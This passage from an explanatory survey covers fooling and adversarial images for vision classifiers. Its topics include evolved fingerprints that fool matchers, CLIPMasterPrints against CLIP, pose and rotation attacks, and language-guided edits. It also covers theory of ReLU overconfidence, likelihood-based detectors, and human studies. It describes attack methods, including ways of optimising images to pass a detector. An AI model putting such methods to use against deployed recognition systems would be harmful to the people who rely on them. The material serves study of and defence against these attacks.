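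The search explains only part of the result, because random images from the generators already produced false matches twice as often as real prints. An older method, which hill-climbed on the positions of ridge endings and forks instead of on images, matched 6.6% of people at the middle setting and 1.9% at the strict setting, where it did slightly better than the evolved image. The two methods use different search algorithms and search spaces, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped the evolved image at the middle setting.

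The images also worked, to varying degrees, on matchers not used in the search. At the middle setting, the inked-style image matched 23.1% of people on an older open-source program but 0.8% on a newer commercial one. The touch-sensor image matched about 3% of people on both.

A generator does not guarantee realistic images. In some runs, the average number in the evolved code was more than three standard deviations from the values used in training, and the fingerprints were visibly distorted. The matchers still found ridge endings and forks in them.

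### One image for many captions

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. One network turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, called an embedding, and another turns the caption $c$ into an embedding $f(c)$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In practice, even a picture and its correct caption score only about 0.3. An image search engine can use CLIP to rank its pictures by their scores for the user's phrase.

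Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for single images that would outscore the correct pictures on many captions at once. Their objective was to raise the score of whichever caption currently fitted worst:

$$\text{maximise } \; \min_{c \in \text{captions}} s(x, c)$$

Averaging the scores would have been a poor choice. An image scoring 0.50, 0.50 and 0.05 on three captions has a higher average than one scoring 0.30 on all three, but it would score far below the correct picture on the third caption.

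For their first test they used the titles and artists of ten famous artworks. The image had 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 colour values, which is far too many for CMA-ES, so they searched the codes that the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system, turns into images. Each code has 7,056 numbers. The search ran for 18,000 iterations with about 31 candidates each, or around 558,000 scored images.

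They also made two images using CLIP's gradients. They started the first from random pixels and put no limit on how much the pixels could change. They made the second with PGD, which started from an existing picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 out of 255.

| Image | Scores on the ten titles | Needs CLIP's weights | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real artworks, each with its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 | – | – |
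| Evolved image | 0.32 to 0.38 | No | 18,000 |
| PGD image | 0.45 to 0.49 | Yes | 1,000 |
| Gradient image from random pixels | 0.54 to 0.55 | Yes | 1,000 |

The evolved image beat nine of the ten artworks and tied with *Las Meninas* to two decimal places. The gradient images easily beat them all and took far less work to produce.

This comparison does not show how much the gradient itself mattered, because the gradient searches could also set every pixel, while evolution could only make images that the decoder can draw. Freiberger and colleagues mention both differences as possible reasons for the lower scores. Gradients can be computed through both networks, so a gradient search over the decoder's 7,056 inputs would have separated the two effects.

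With 7,056 dimensions to search, CMA-ES also probably behaved much like a simpler algorithm that adjusts only the cloud's centre and width. At Hansen's default learning rates, 18,000 iterations would change the cloud's shape by less than 1%, except along directions in which the search kept moving.

In a second test, the researchers targeted 25 ImageNet labels and compared each fooling image with the 1,250 validation photographs for those labels. The evolved image outscored 97.92% of them. It also outscored 74% of the photographs from the other 975 classes, on labels that the search had never used. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to similarity in meaning between labels. In further tests, PGD images made for some kinds of dog or vegetable did score well on other kinds. But a gain across so many random labels could also mean that the image had moved closer to captions in general.

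### The gap between pictures and captions

CLIP's image embeddings lie in one region and its caption embeddings in another, which researchers call the modality gap. A score of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so a photograph's embedding is still far from that of its own caption. Freiberger and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit this gap, because an image that doesn't have to resemble the training photographs can have an embedding outside their region and closer to many captions at once. The best image found with gradients was about 57 degrees from all ten titles.

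Their PGD image supports this. It still looks like the original picture to a person, but the embeddings of the two images have a similarity of only 0.29.

If the gap between image and caption embeddings is to blame, narrowing it should help. The researchers halved the gap by shifting every embedding towards the other group by a quarter of the distance between the two groups' averages. They chose this amount to keep CLIP's accuracy close to its original level. The table shows the share of real photographs that each fooling image outscored on the 25 labels.

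| Search | Original model | Same image, shifted model | New image made against the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The shift almost completely disabled the old images, but an attacker who knew about it could make new ones that still beat between 39% and 63% of the real photographs. The last column is the better measure of the defence, and by that measure the shift helps considerably but doesn't solve the problem. The improvement is also decent evidence that the gap is part of the cause.

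Retraining CLIP did worse. The researchers added random noise and newly evolved images to its training data under a special label. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image, but a new search from scratch found an image that scored about as well as real photographs. Nguyen and his co-workers had the same problem when they retrained their digit networks.

A separate detector, trained to recognise PGD images, was right 99.01% of the time on a test set that was half fooling images. Real collections contain few such images. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms in a collection of a million. The fooling images in the test were all PGD images made in the same way as the training examples, so the test did not measure how well the detector recognises evolved ones.

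Newer models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable to PGD images. Freiberger and colleagues did not report an evolutionary attack on them, so it is less clear how well they resist attackers who don't have access to their weights.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

Poses are easier to interpret than generator codes, which have no obvious meaning, so that it is hard to say what a search over them changed. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) took 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, and varied only six quantities, three for position and three for rotation. Each object's shape, colours and surface stayed the same.

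They tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015. It correctly labelled 83% of ordinary views of the objects, but only 3.09% of randomly chosen poses for the median object. It often misclassified a school bus on its side or a fire truck seen from below.

The 3.09% figure makes the classifier look worse than it is. Some random poses put the object far from the camera, where it covers few pixels, and most of the correct answers came from close range. People would presumably fail on some of the distant poses too. The classifier also had low confidence in its wrong answers, with a median of 0.21.

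Alcorn and colleagues got better evidence of fragility from a second test, in which they started from poses that the classifier had labelled correctly and changed one quantity at a time. For a typical object, they could find an error by tilting it 8 degrees forwards or backwards, or by moving it two pixels sideways.

They also compared three ways of finding a pose that would produce a chosen wrong label. All three used the same six quantities:

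- Random search reached the chosen label in 78% of trials.
- Gradient estimation, which nudged each quantity up and down and compared the scores, reached it in 92%.
- Backpropagation through a special renderer, which can pass gradients from the image back to the pose, reached it in 32%.

The estimated gradient did best, but it used 18 queries per step because the program stored each angle as two numbers, whereas random search used one per iteration. Both methods had 100 iterations. The backpropagation result is not directly comparable either, since that renderer used different lighting and drew the objects less accurately. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients noisy. Even with full access to a model's gradients, an attacker can evidently do worse than one who picks poses at random.

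Poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time, but this is weak evidence of transfer because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, provides better evidence. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 and on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 labelled correctly.

Alcorn and colleagues suggest that photographers rarely take pictures of upside-down buses, so training sets contain few of them. But adding strange poses to the training set helped mainly with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, while on new objects of the same classes it was still 89.2%, perhaps because thirty objects are too few to learn from.

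### Rotating and shifting a photograph

Rotating and shifting ordinary photographs can cause errors even when the objects in them aren't in strange poses. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They had only three quantities to search, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, which is few enough to try a grid of 775 combinations.

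This is the cleanest comparison of search methods in this group because every method searched the same three quantities on the same networks. The table gives the share of test images each network still labelled correctly.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient, 200 steps from a random start | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
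| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Full grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient attack did no better than a single random change.

To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as the image rotates and shifts. The loss has many low peaks, where a gradient attack gets stuck, and on MNIST it also has large flat areas, which give the attack no slope to follow. This differs from gradient masking because nobody had added a defence, and the gradients gave the correct slope at each point but were little help in finding the worst rotation.

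For small pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reached similar losses from many random starts. One likely reason for the difference is the number of directions. Points that are peaks in all three directions are common, but peaks in hundreds of thousands of directions at once should be much rarer. If so, shrinking the space makes random search easier and can make gradient search harder.

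The gradient attack might have done better with several starting points, since each start is a random try. Still, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), by a separate group, also concludes that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and shifts. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly more, so a coarse grid seems to find most of the errors.

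Training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection. An MNIST network trained with PGD kept only 1.2% accuracy under the grid attack, compared with 26% for the ordinary network. Training on random rotations raised the figure to 96% on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet. The best ImageNet result, 56%, came from training on the worst of ten random changes and then taking a majority vote over several altered copies of each picture.

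### Changing the scene with words

Rotations are easy to list, but changes such as fog or a new background are not. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) searched over written instructions instead. The attacker can see the model's scores and query it at most 100 times per image.

In each round, a language model that can read images proposes three edits to the photograph: one to the background, one to the weather and one to the object's material or colour. An image editor makes the edits, and the classifier scores the results. The attack score is the highest confidence in any wrong label minus the confidence in the correct one, so a positive score means success. The language model then receives the most successful edit and proposes similar ones. The program also combines edits, such as a snowy background and a rusty surface,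 and keeps a combination only if it raises the score.

Across eight ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded on 78% to 98% of images. Successful attacks took an average of 6 to 15 queries, depending on the classifier. SPOOF needed thousands of queries per class, but it had to start from a blank image and reach near-certainty in a chosen label, whereas this attack starts from a real photograph and succeeds with any wrong label.

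Song and colleagues compared their attack with four other query-based attacks, and theirs had the highest success rate on every classifier. On Swin, a vision transformer, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 24% for the next best attack. But most query-based attacks are limited to small pixel changes, and replacing a whole background is a much larger change. Because the attacks differ in search method, search space and permitted amount of change, the result can't show that language models search better.

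The edits must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If a new background contains another object, the "wrong" label could be reasonable. The researchers therefore counted an attack as a failure if the classifier chose a label that the instruction had named. The language model also checked that the main object was still present and that the edit looked plausible. No people judged the images for the reported success rates, so the rates would be too high if the language model missed damaged objects.

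Some instructions also worked on other photographs. Song and colleagues applied the edits found against Swin to new images of the same classes, without further queries, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 49% of the results. This figure appears to include photographs that ResNet-50 would have mislabelled unedited, and the ResNet-50 in Engstrom's experiments mislabelled 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Edits that the same language model wrote without guidance from the search are a better comparison, and they produced a 33% error rate. The search therefore seems to have found something about each class that ResNet-50 and Swin both handle badly, although ordinary editing accounts for many of the errors.

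## Theory: why a classifier can be confident about images unlike its training data

Evolution, gradient ascent and random changes to single pixels have all produced fooling images, so the cause is probably in the classifiers rather than the search methods. Most of the proposed explanations also suggest a remedy, and researchers have tested several of these remedies.

### Labels that cover every possible image

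Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that a discriminative model learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given an image $x$. It does this by drawing boundaries that divide all possible images, including ones no camera would ever take, among its labels. The examples of a class may fill only a tiny part of that class's region. An image deep inside the lion region can therefore get near-certain confidence even if it is far from any photograph of a lion.

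A generative model learns $p(x, y)$, which describes how images and labels occur together. One can compute $p(x)$ from it, a measure of how common images like $x$ are. Nguyen and colleagues suggested discounting a classifier's confidence when $p(x)$ is low. They couldn't test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet photographs.

Their hypothesis explains why confident regions far from the data can exist, but not why they should be common. A discriminative model could in principle give every label equal confidence away from its training examples, and one old design does. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each class score is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples $x_l$:

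$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training example, all of an RBF network's basis functions fade to zero, so the class scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each class nearly the same confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) and calculated how far from the data an input must be. RBF networks are discriminative too, so learning $p(y \mid x)$ can't be the whole cause of overconfidence.

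### Confidence in random noise

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this confidence to linearity. A score that is a weighted sum keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of the weights, even where there are no training examples. They discussed "rubbish class" inputs, an older name for inputs that a person would put in none of the available classes.

To test this, they generated 10,000 noise images, drawing each pixel from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a digit classifier gave any digit more than 50% confidence.

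| Digit classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Deep network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| One weighted sum per digit, with softmax | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

These results fit the linear explanation well. The third classifier has no hidden layers and still fails on most of the noise, while the RBF network fails on none of it. Replacing softmax helped the deep network somewhat, so part of the problem comes from forcing the confidences to add up to 100%.

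Goodfellow and colleagues used random noise without any search, and called the evolutionary algorithms "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. But an attacker using random noise has little control over the label. The deep network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. To get a chosen label on CIFAR-10, the researchers added one gradient step to each noise image, which worked on 75.3% of attempts, averaged over the ten classes.

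The noise was also unusually extreme. MNIST brightness runs from 0 to 1, but half the values drawn from this bell curve are negative and another 16% are above 1, so none of these images could appear on a screen. Hein and colleagues kept their noise between 0 and 1, and an ordinary MNIST network's top confidence on it averaged only 46.3%. On CIFAR-10 the average was 82.5%. They used different networks and smoothed their noise, so the comparison is loose, but out-of-range pixel values may account for some of the errors in the table.

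### Why confidence tends to 100% far away

Hein and colleagues proved that most networks of a common type become overconfident far from the data. The type uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The argument has four steps:

1. For any given image, each unit is either on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). As long as no unit switches, every class score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.
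2. The images that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it.
3. Multiply every value in an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The image moves outwards along a straight ray, which crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one for good.
4. In that last region, each score is a straight line in $\alpha$, namely $f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha s_k + a_k$. The score with the steepest slope $s_k$ eventually outgrows all the others, and its softmax confidence tends to 1.

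The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate this condition. Even when the condition holds, two slopes can be equal in a few exceptional directions, so the theorem applies to almost every starting image.

Suppose there are two classes, whose scores rise by 0.3 and 0.2 per unit of distance, and ignore the constants. The gap between the scores at distance $d$ is $0.1d$, and the confidence in the first class is

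$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1d}}$$

The confidence is 73.1% at distance 10, 99.3% at distance 50 and about 99.995% at distance 100, where the gap between the two logits is 10. It gets this high even though the two slopes are similar, and the direction need not have anything to do with what either class looks like.

Adjusting the confidences afterwards doesn't help. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. If the constant is 10, the example reaches 99.995% confidence at distance 1,000 instead of 100. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because these inputs have high confidence.

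### Images within the legal range

The theorem guarantees high confidence at some distance, but inputs that far away may have pixel values well outside the legal range. It therefore doesn't explain the evolved images, whose pixel values were all legal. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

To measure how far out their networks became overconfident, they multiplied random noise until confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. When the scaled images were clipped back into the legal range, ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence in at least 98.7% of them. With a multiplier of 8.1, clipping would leave about 88% of the values at their maximum, so these images were mostly white, with scattered darker values. Legal fooling images are evidently easy to find this way,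 but the theorem doesn't predict this, because clipping moves an image off its ray.

The theorem also does not apply to ViT-B/16, the vision transformer that Gupta, Adami and Dolson easily fooled with noise. Its layers use operations besides ReLUs and weighted sums, so its scores need not follow straight lines.

Local linearity is a better explanation for legal images. As shown earlier, tiny changes to every pixel value can add up to a large change in a score. That calculation doesn't depend on the starting image, so it applies to noise as much as to a photograph. Hein and colleagues confirmed this for real networks by running PGD from legal noise images, changing each value by at most 0.3. The average confidence of ordinary networks rose to 100.0% on all four datasets they tried, although their confidence on most of the noise images had started well below that.

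The most likely explanation for the evolved images is therefore that small effects add up over many pixels, and that ordinary training doesn't penalize high confidence on images unlike the training examples. This doesn't explain why AlexNet associates red stitching with baseballs, which depends on what it learned from its training photographs.

None of these arguments mentions how anyone finds the image, so hiding the gradient would do nothing to remove the confident regions.

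### Checking how likely an image is

By 2018, generative models had improved enough to try the remedy that Nguyen and colleagues had proposed. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on one set of images and measured the likelihood the models assigned to images from another set. An image's likelihood is the model's probability density at that image, which should be high for images like the training data and low for images unlike it.

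One of their models was Glow, a normalizing flow, which converts images into random noise through reversible steps and can compute likelihoods exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

| Images shown to the model | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
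| Plain mid-grey square | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on. The difference was 1.075 bits per value, and each image has 3,072 values, so the density of a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times as high. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models didn't fix it. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly assigned lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

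Nalisnick and colleagues attributed this to the house-number pictures having roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but less variation. The house-number pictures therefore lie near the middle of the training distribution, where density is high. The mathematical argument is a rough approximation for a simplified Glow, but a further experiment supports it. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets of pictures.

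A likelihood check would probably catch the evolved static, which resembles the random noise in the table. It seems much less likely to catch smooth CPPN patterns or SPOOF's nearly black squares, since plain images get the highest likelihoods. These are inferences, because Nalisnick and colleagues didn't test evolved images. If they are right, an attacker could also help an image pass the check by lowering its contrast, as long as the classifier stayed confident.

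### Attempts to repair the likelihood check

One reply is that a region of high density can contain very little probability. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost every random draw lands about 55 units away because the region near the centre has so little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) therefore proposed that a detector should flag images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. The paper also reported that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

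*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains the error in a similar way. Simple images can occupy a very thin slice of image space. A slice with a density of 1,000 and a volume of one billionth holds only a millionth of the total probability, so the model would almost never generate an image from it. The paper's detector estimates how many directions an image can vary in while remaining plausible under the model, and it accepts an image only if both this number and the likelihood are high.

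*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) objects that density depends on how the data are encoded. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the density is 1 everywhere. If we store $z = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for a dark pixel at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.56 for a bright one at $x = 0.9$. The pictures haven't changed, but the dark pixel now looks nine times as likely as the bright one. The paper shows that a suitable change of this kind can make every image equally dense, so the typicality test fails too.

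Their argument proves that a perfect density model isn't enough without further assumptions about what counts as unusual. Density on ordinary pixel values could still work, and experiments are needed to find out how well.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) re-tested several of these ideas on a modern flow model and added their own. Their detector converts an image back into noise. For a familiar image, the noise values should look like independent draws from a bell curve, so the detector checks them for a wrong distribution and for repeating patterns. The table gives the chance that each method scores a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one; guessing would give 0.5. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces.

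| Method | Trained on CIFAR-10, shown SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, shown CelebA | Trained on CelebA, shown SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 |
| Likelihood adjusted for how well the image compresses | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 |
| Bomatter and colleagues' detector | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |

Raw likelihood still fails badly on a 2026 model. Typicality and the compression adjustment fix the well-known CIFAR-10 and SVHN case but do worse than guessing on another pair of datasets. The new detector is much better, though with a score of 0.671 it often fails to distinguish faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. It also tends to flag ordinary pictures with large plain backgrounds.

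*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that most of the earlier repairs reduce an image to one number or a few. An attacker could exploit this by adding the detector's number to an evolutionary algorithm's fitness function and selecting for images that score well on both the classifier and the detector. Bomatter and colleagues tested ordinary datasets and photographs with added blur, fog or noise, none of them optimised to pass the detector.

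### Classifiers built from generative models

A generative model can also do the classifying. A generative classifier learns $p(x \mid y)$, the likelihood of an image for each label, and converts the results into confidences with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\, p(y')}$$

Dividing by $p(x)$ makes the confidences add up to 100% again, so this doesn't remove the problem by itself. For example, a classifier of 3s and 8s might give a piece of static a log-likelihood of −5,000 as a 3 and −5,010 as an 8. If both digits are equally common, its confidence in "3" is 99.995%, although the static is very improbable as either digit. To avoid this, the classifier also has to take the value of $p(x)$ into account.

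Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that a generative model can still fail on perturbed images. Their model misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits but 97.5% of digits perturbed by 0.25 with the sign method.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, got much better results by learning a separate distribution for each digit. They attacked the model using gradients, scores only, labels only and transferred images, and designed another attack to exploit its structure. The model was more robust than earlier ones under three distance limits, and most successful attacks had to change the digit towards something people would also find ambiguous.

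However, *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) reports that classifiers of this kind were robust on MNIST but not on the harder CIFAR-10. It also proves that even a nearly perfect classifier of this kind is not guaranteed to have a high probability of rejecting perturbed images.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have renewed interest in the approach. To classify an image, a diffusion classifier adds noise to it, predicts that noise once for each candidate label, and chooses the label with the smallest prediction error. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), earlier studies found that such classifiers resist adversarial perturbations and make errors similar to people's. These classifiers are slow, though, because they make separate predictions for every label.

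An alternative that takes less computation is to train a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) found meaningful robustness this way on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but less than in the best networks trained directly on adversarial examples. These experiments measured resistance to small changes, so they provide little evidence about whether a generative classifier would reject an evolved pattern.

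### Training for low confidence

Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on batches that were half ordinary labelled images and half smoothed noise, using a loss that rose with the network's highest confidence on the noise. The network learned to spread its confidence on noise evenly across the classes, without the extra "fooling image" label that Nguyen and colleagues had used to retrain their networks.

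In a stronger version, called ACET, PGD first alters each noise image $z$ to raise the network's confidence, and the network trains on the result. The loss becomes

$$\text{loss}(x, y) + \max_{\lVert u - z \rVert_\infty \le 0.3} \; \max_k \, \log p_k(u)$$

where $p_k(u)$ is the confidence in class $k$ for the altered noise $u$. The table shows the average top confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

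| Images shown | Ordinary training | Low confidence on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered by PGD | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

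Training on plain noise barely helped once PGD altered the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that a digit network trained to reject Gaussian noise did so perfectly, but still failed when they added one gradient step. ACET solved this problem without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs.

ACET's robustness to evolutionary search is less clear. The test used PGD and the same kind of noise as the training. A network with uniform confidence around noise images also has almost no gradient there, so PGD could fail even if confident images existed slightly further away. An evolutionary search, or one that starts from CPPN patterns, would be a better test, but Hein and colleagues reported neither.

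In their scaling experiment, ACET reduced the share of scaled and clipped noise images classified with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN. Without clipping, the ACET networks could still reach 99.9% confidence, as the theorem implies for any ReLU network.

Training on noise also didn't help the network handle real photographs of unfamiliar objects, as the CIFAR-100 row shows. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich replaced the noise with large collections of unrelated photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues credit this approach with reducing the confusion between CIFAR-10 and house numbers in one type of generative model.

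Some later methods replace such tests with proofs. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) cites several that put an upper limit on a classifier's confidence everywhere within a given distance of an input. The limit holds against any search, with or without gradients, but only within that distance.

### Errors far from the data and errors close to it

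Low confidence in every label is the best possible result for a fooling image, but for a perturbed image of a cat it means the classifier has failed to recognise the cat.

The RBF network made no errors on Goodfellow's noise but misclassified 55.4% of perturbed digits. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, so an operator could reject them, but the digits would still be unclassified. RBF networks also generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried building deeper networks from similar units, but the ones that resisted perturbation had high error rates even on their training data.

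The same training can affect the two problems differently. On CIFAR-10, ACET cut confidence in altered noise almost to the minimum, but confidence was no better than chance at separating perturbed photographs from ordinary ones. On SVHN, confidence separated them considerably better. In Goodfellow's experiments, training on perturbed digits reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, while training on noise did not improve it significantly. That makes sense if training on perturbed digits teaches a network something about digits, while training on noise mostly teaches it to recognise noise.

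Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that an attacker could change how confident current vision-language models are without changing the wording of their answers. Altering each pixel value of a real image by at most 8/255 could make the models less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones.

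## Tests with human viewers: are the images really unrecognizable?

Nguyen and colleagues called their evolved images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but collected no data from viewers. The claim needs testing, because labelling a picture "bagel" is a much stranger mistake if people see nothing in it than if they see something round and golden.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with 1,800 people and concluded that people can often tell which label a network will give an image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers then reanalysed the data, ran five more experiments, and argued that people and networks agree only weakly; the two groups differ mostly over what counts as agreement.

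### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. In the first experiment, each person saw 48 CPPN images evolved against AlexNet. Each image had two labels under it: AlexNet's label for that image and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and 98% of people picked it more often than chance.

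A random label can be easy to rule out. People might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because of its colour. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, which was "pretzel" for the blob, and agreement fell to 62%.

In the next two experiments, people saw all 48 labels at once. In the first, 88% of them beat chance at guessing the machine's answer. A separate group was asked "What is this?" instead, and 90% of them beat chance, so the result doesn't depend on people reasoning about machines.

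The static-like images were a harder test. Eight of them stayed on the screen while labels appeared one at a time, each with five photographs of the object. For each label, people chose the image that matched best. Zhou and Firestone point out that very close inspection reveals a small object-like patch in each image, often near the centre.

The other three experiments used non-evolved images: altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 3D objects with altered surfaces.

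### How much people agreed

Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement in all eight experiments. The table shows it next to the share of people who beat chance, the main measure Zhou and Firestone reported.

| Images | Options | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, random rival label | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns, AlexNet's second choice as rival | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
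| Evolved patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the tests with 48 labels. Someone guessing at random should match AlexNet on one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. To see what this measure would give for people who learned nothing from the images, Dujmović and colleagues imagined blindfolded participants. The probability that one of them gets exactly $k$ matches is

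$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives 36.4% for no matches and 37.2% for one, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the 37.2% to the 26.4% gives 45%. So 45% of people guessing without seeing the images would count as agreeing with the network.

The 88% is still far above that baseline, but it is a poor measure of how much each person agreed with AlexNet. The average person matched AlexNet on about five images and disagreed with it on 43. None of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

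*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a post on a researcher's blog, counted only people whose own scores were significantly above chance. By that count, the 88% falls to 47.4%, and the 81% for static falls to 8.4%. The drops are less severe than they look because the baselines fall too. Fewer than 2% of people guessing at random would get the four matches needed to qualify with 48 labels, and well under 1% would get the five out of eight needed with static.

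The blog post's stronger point is that people saw the same eight images on every trial of the static test, so they could rule out the ones they had already used. Average agreement rose from about 23% on the first trial to 35% on the last. Zhou and Firestone read the rise as a practice effect, but elimination could also explain it. Neither practice nor elimination explains the first trial, where agreement was already well above the 12.5% expected by chance.

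Agreement also varied a lot between images. One of the evolved patterns, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chainlink fence, and many people chose that label. But for 75% of the images in the 48-label guessing test, the most popular human answer differed from AlexNet's.

### Closer rivals and other images

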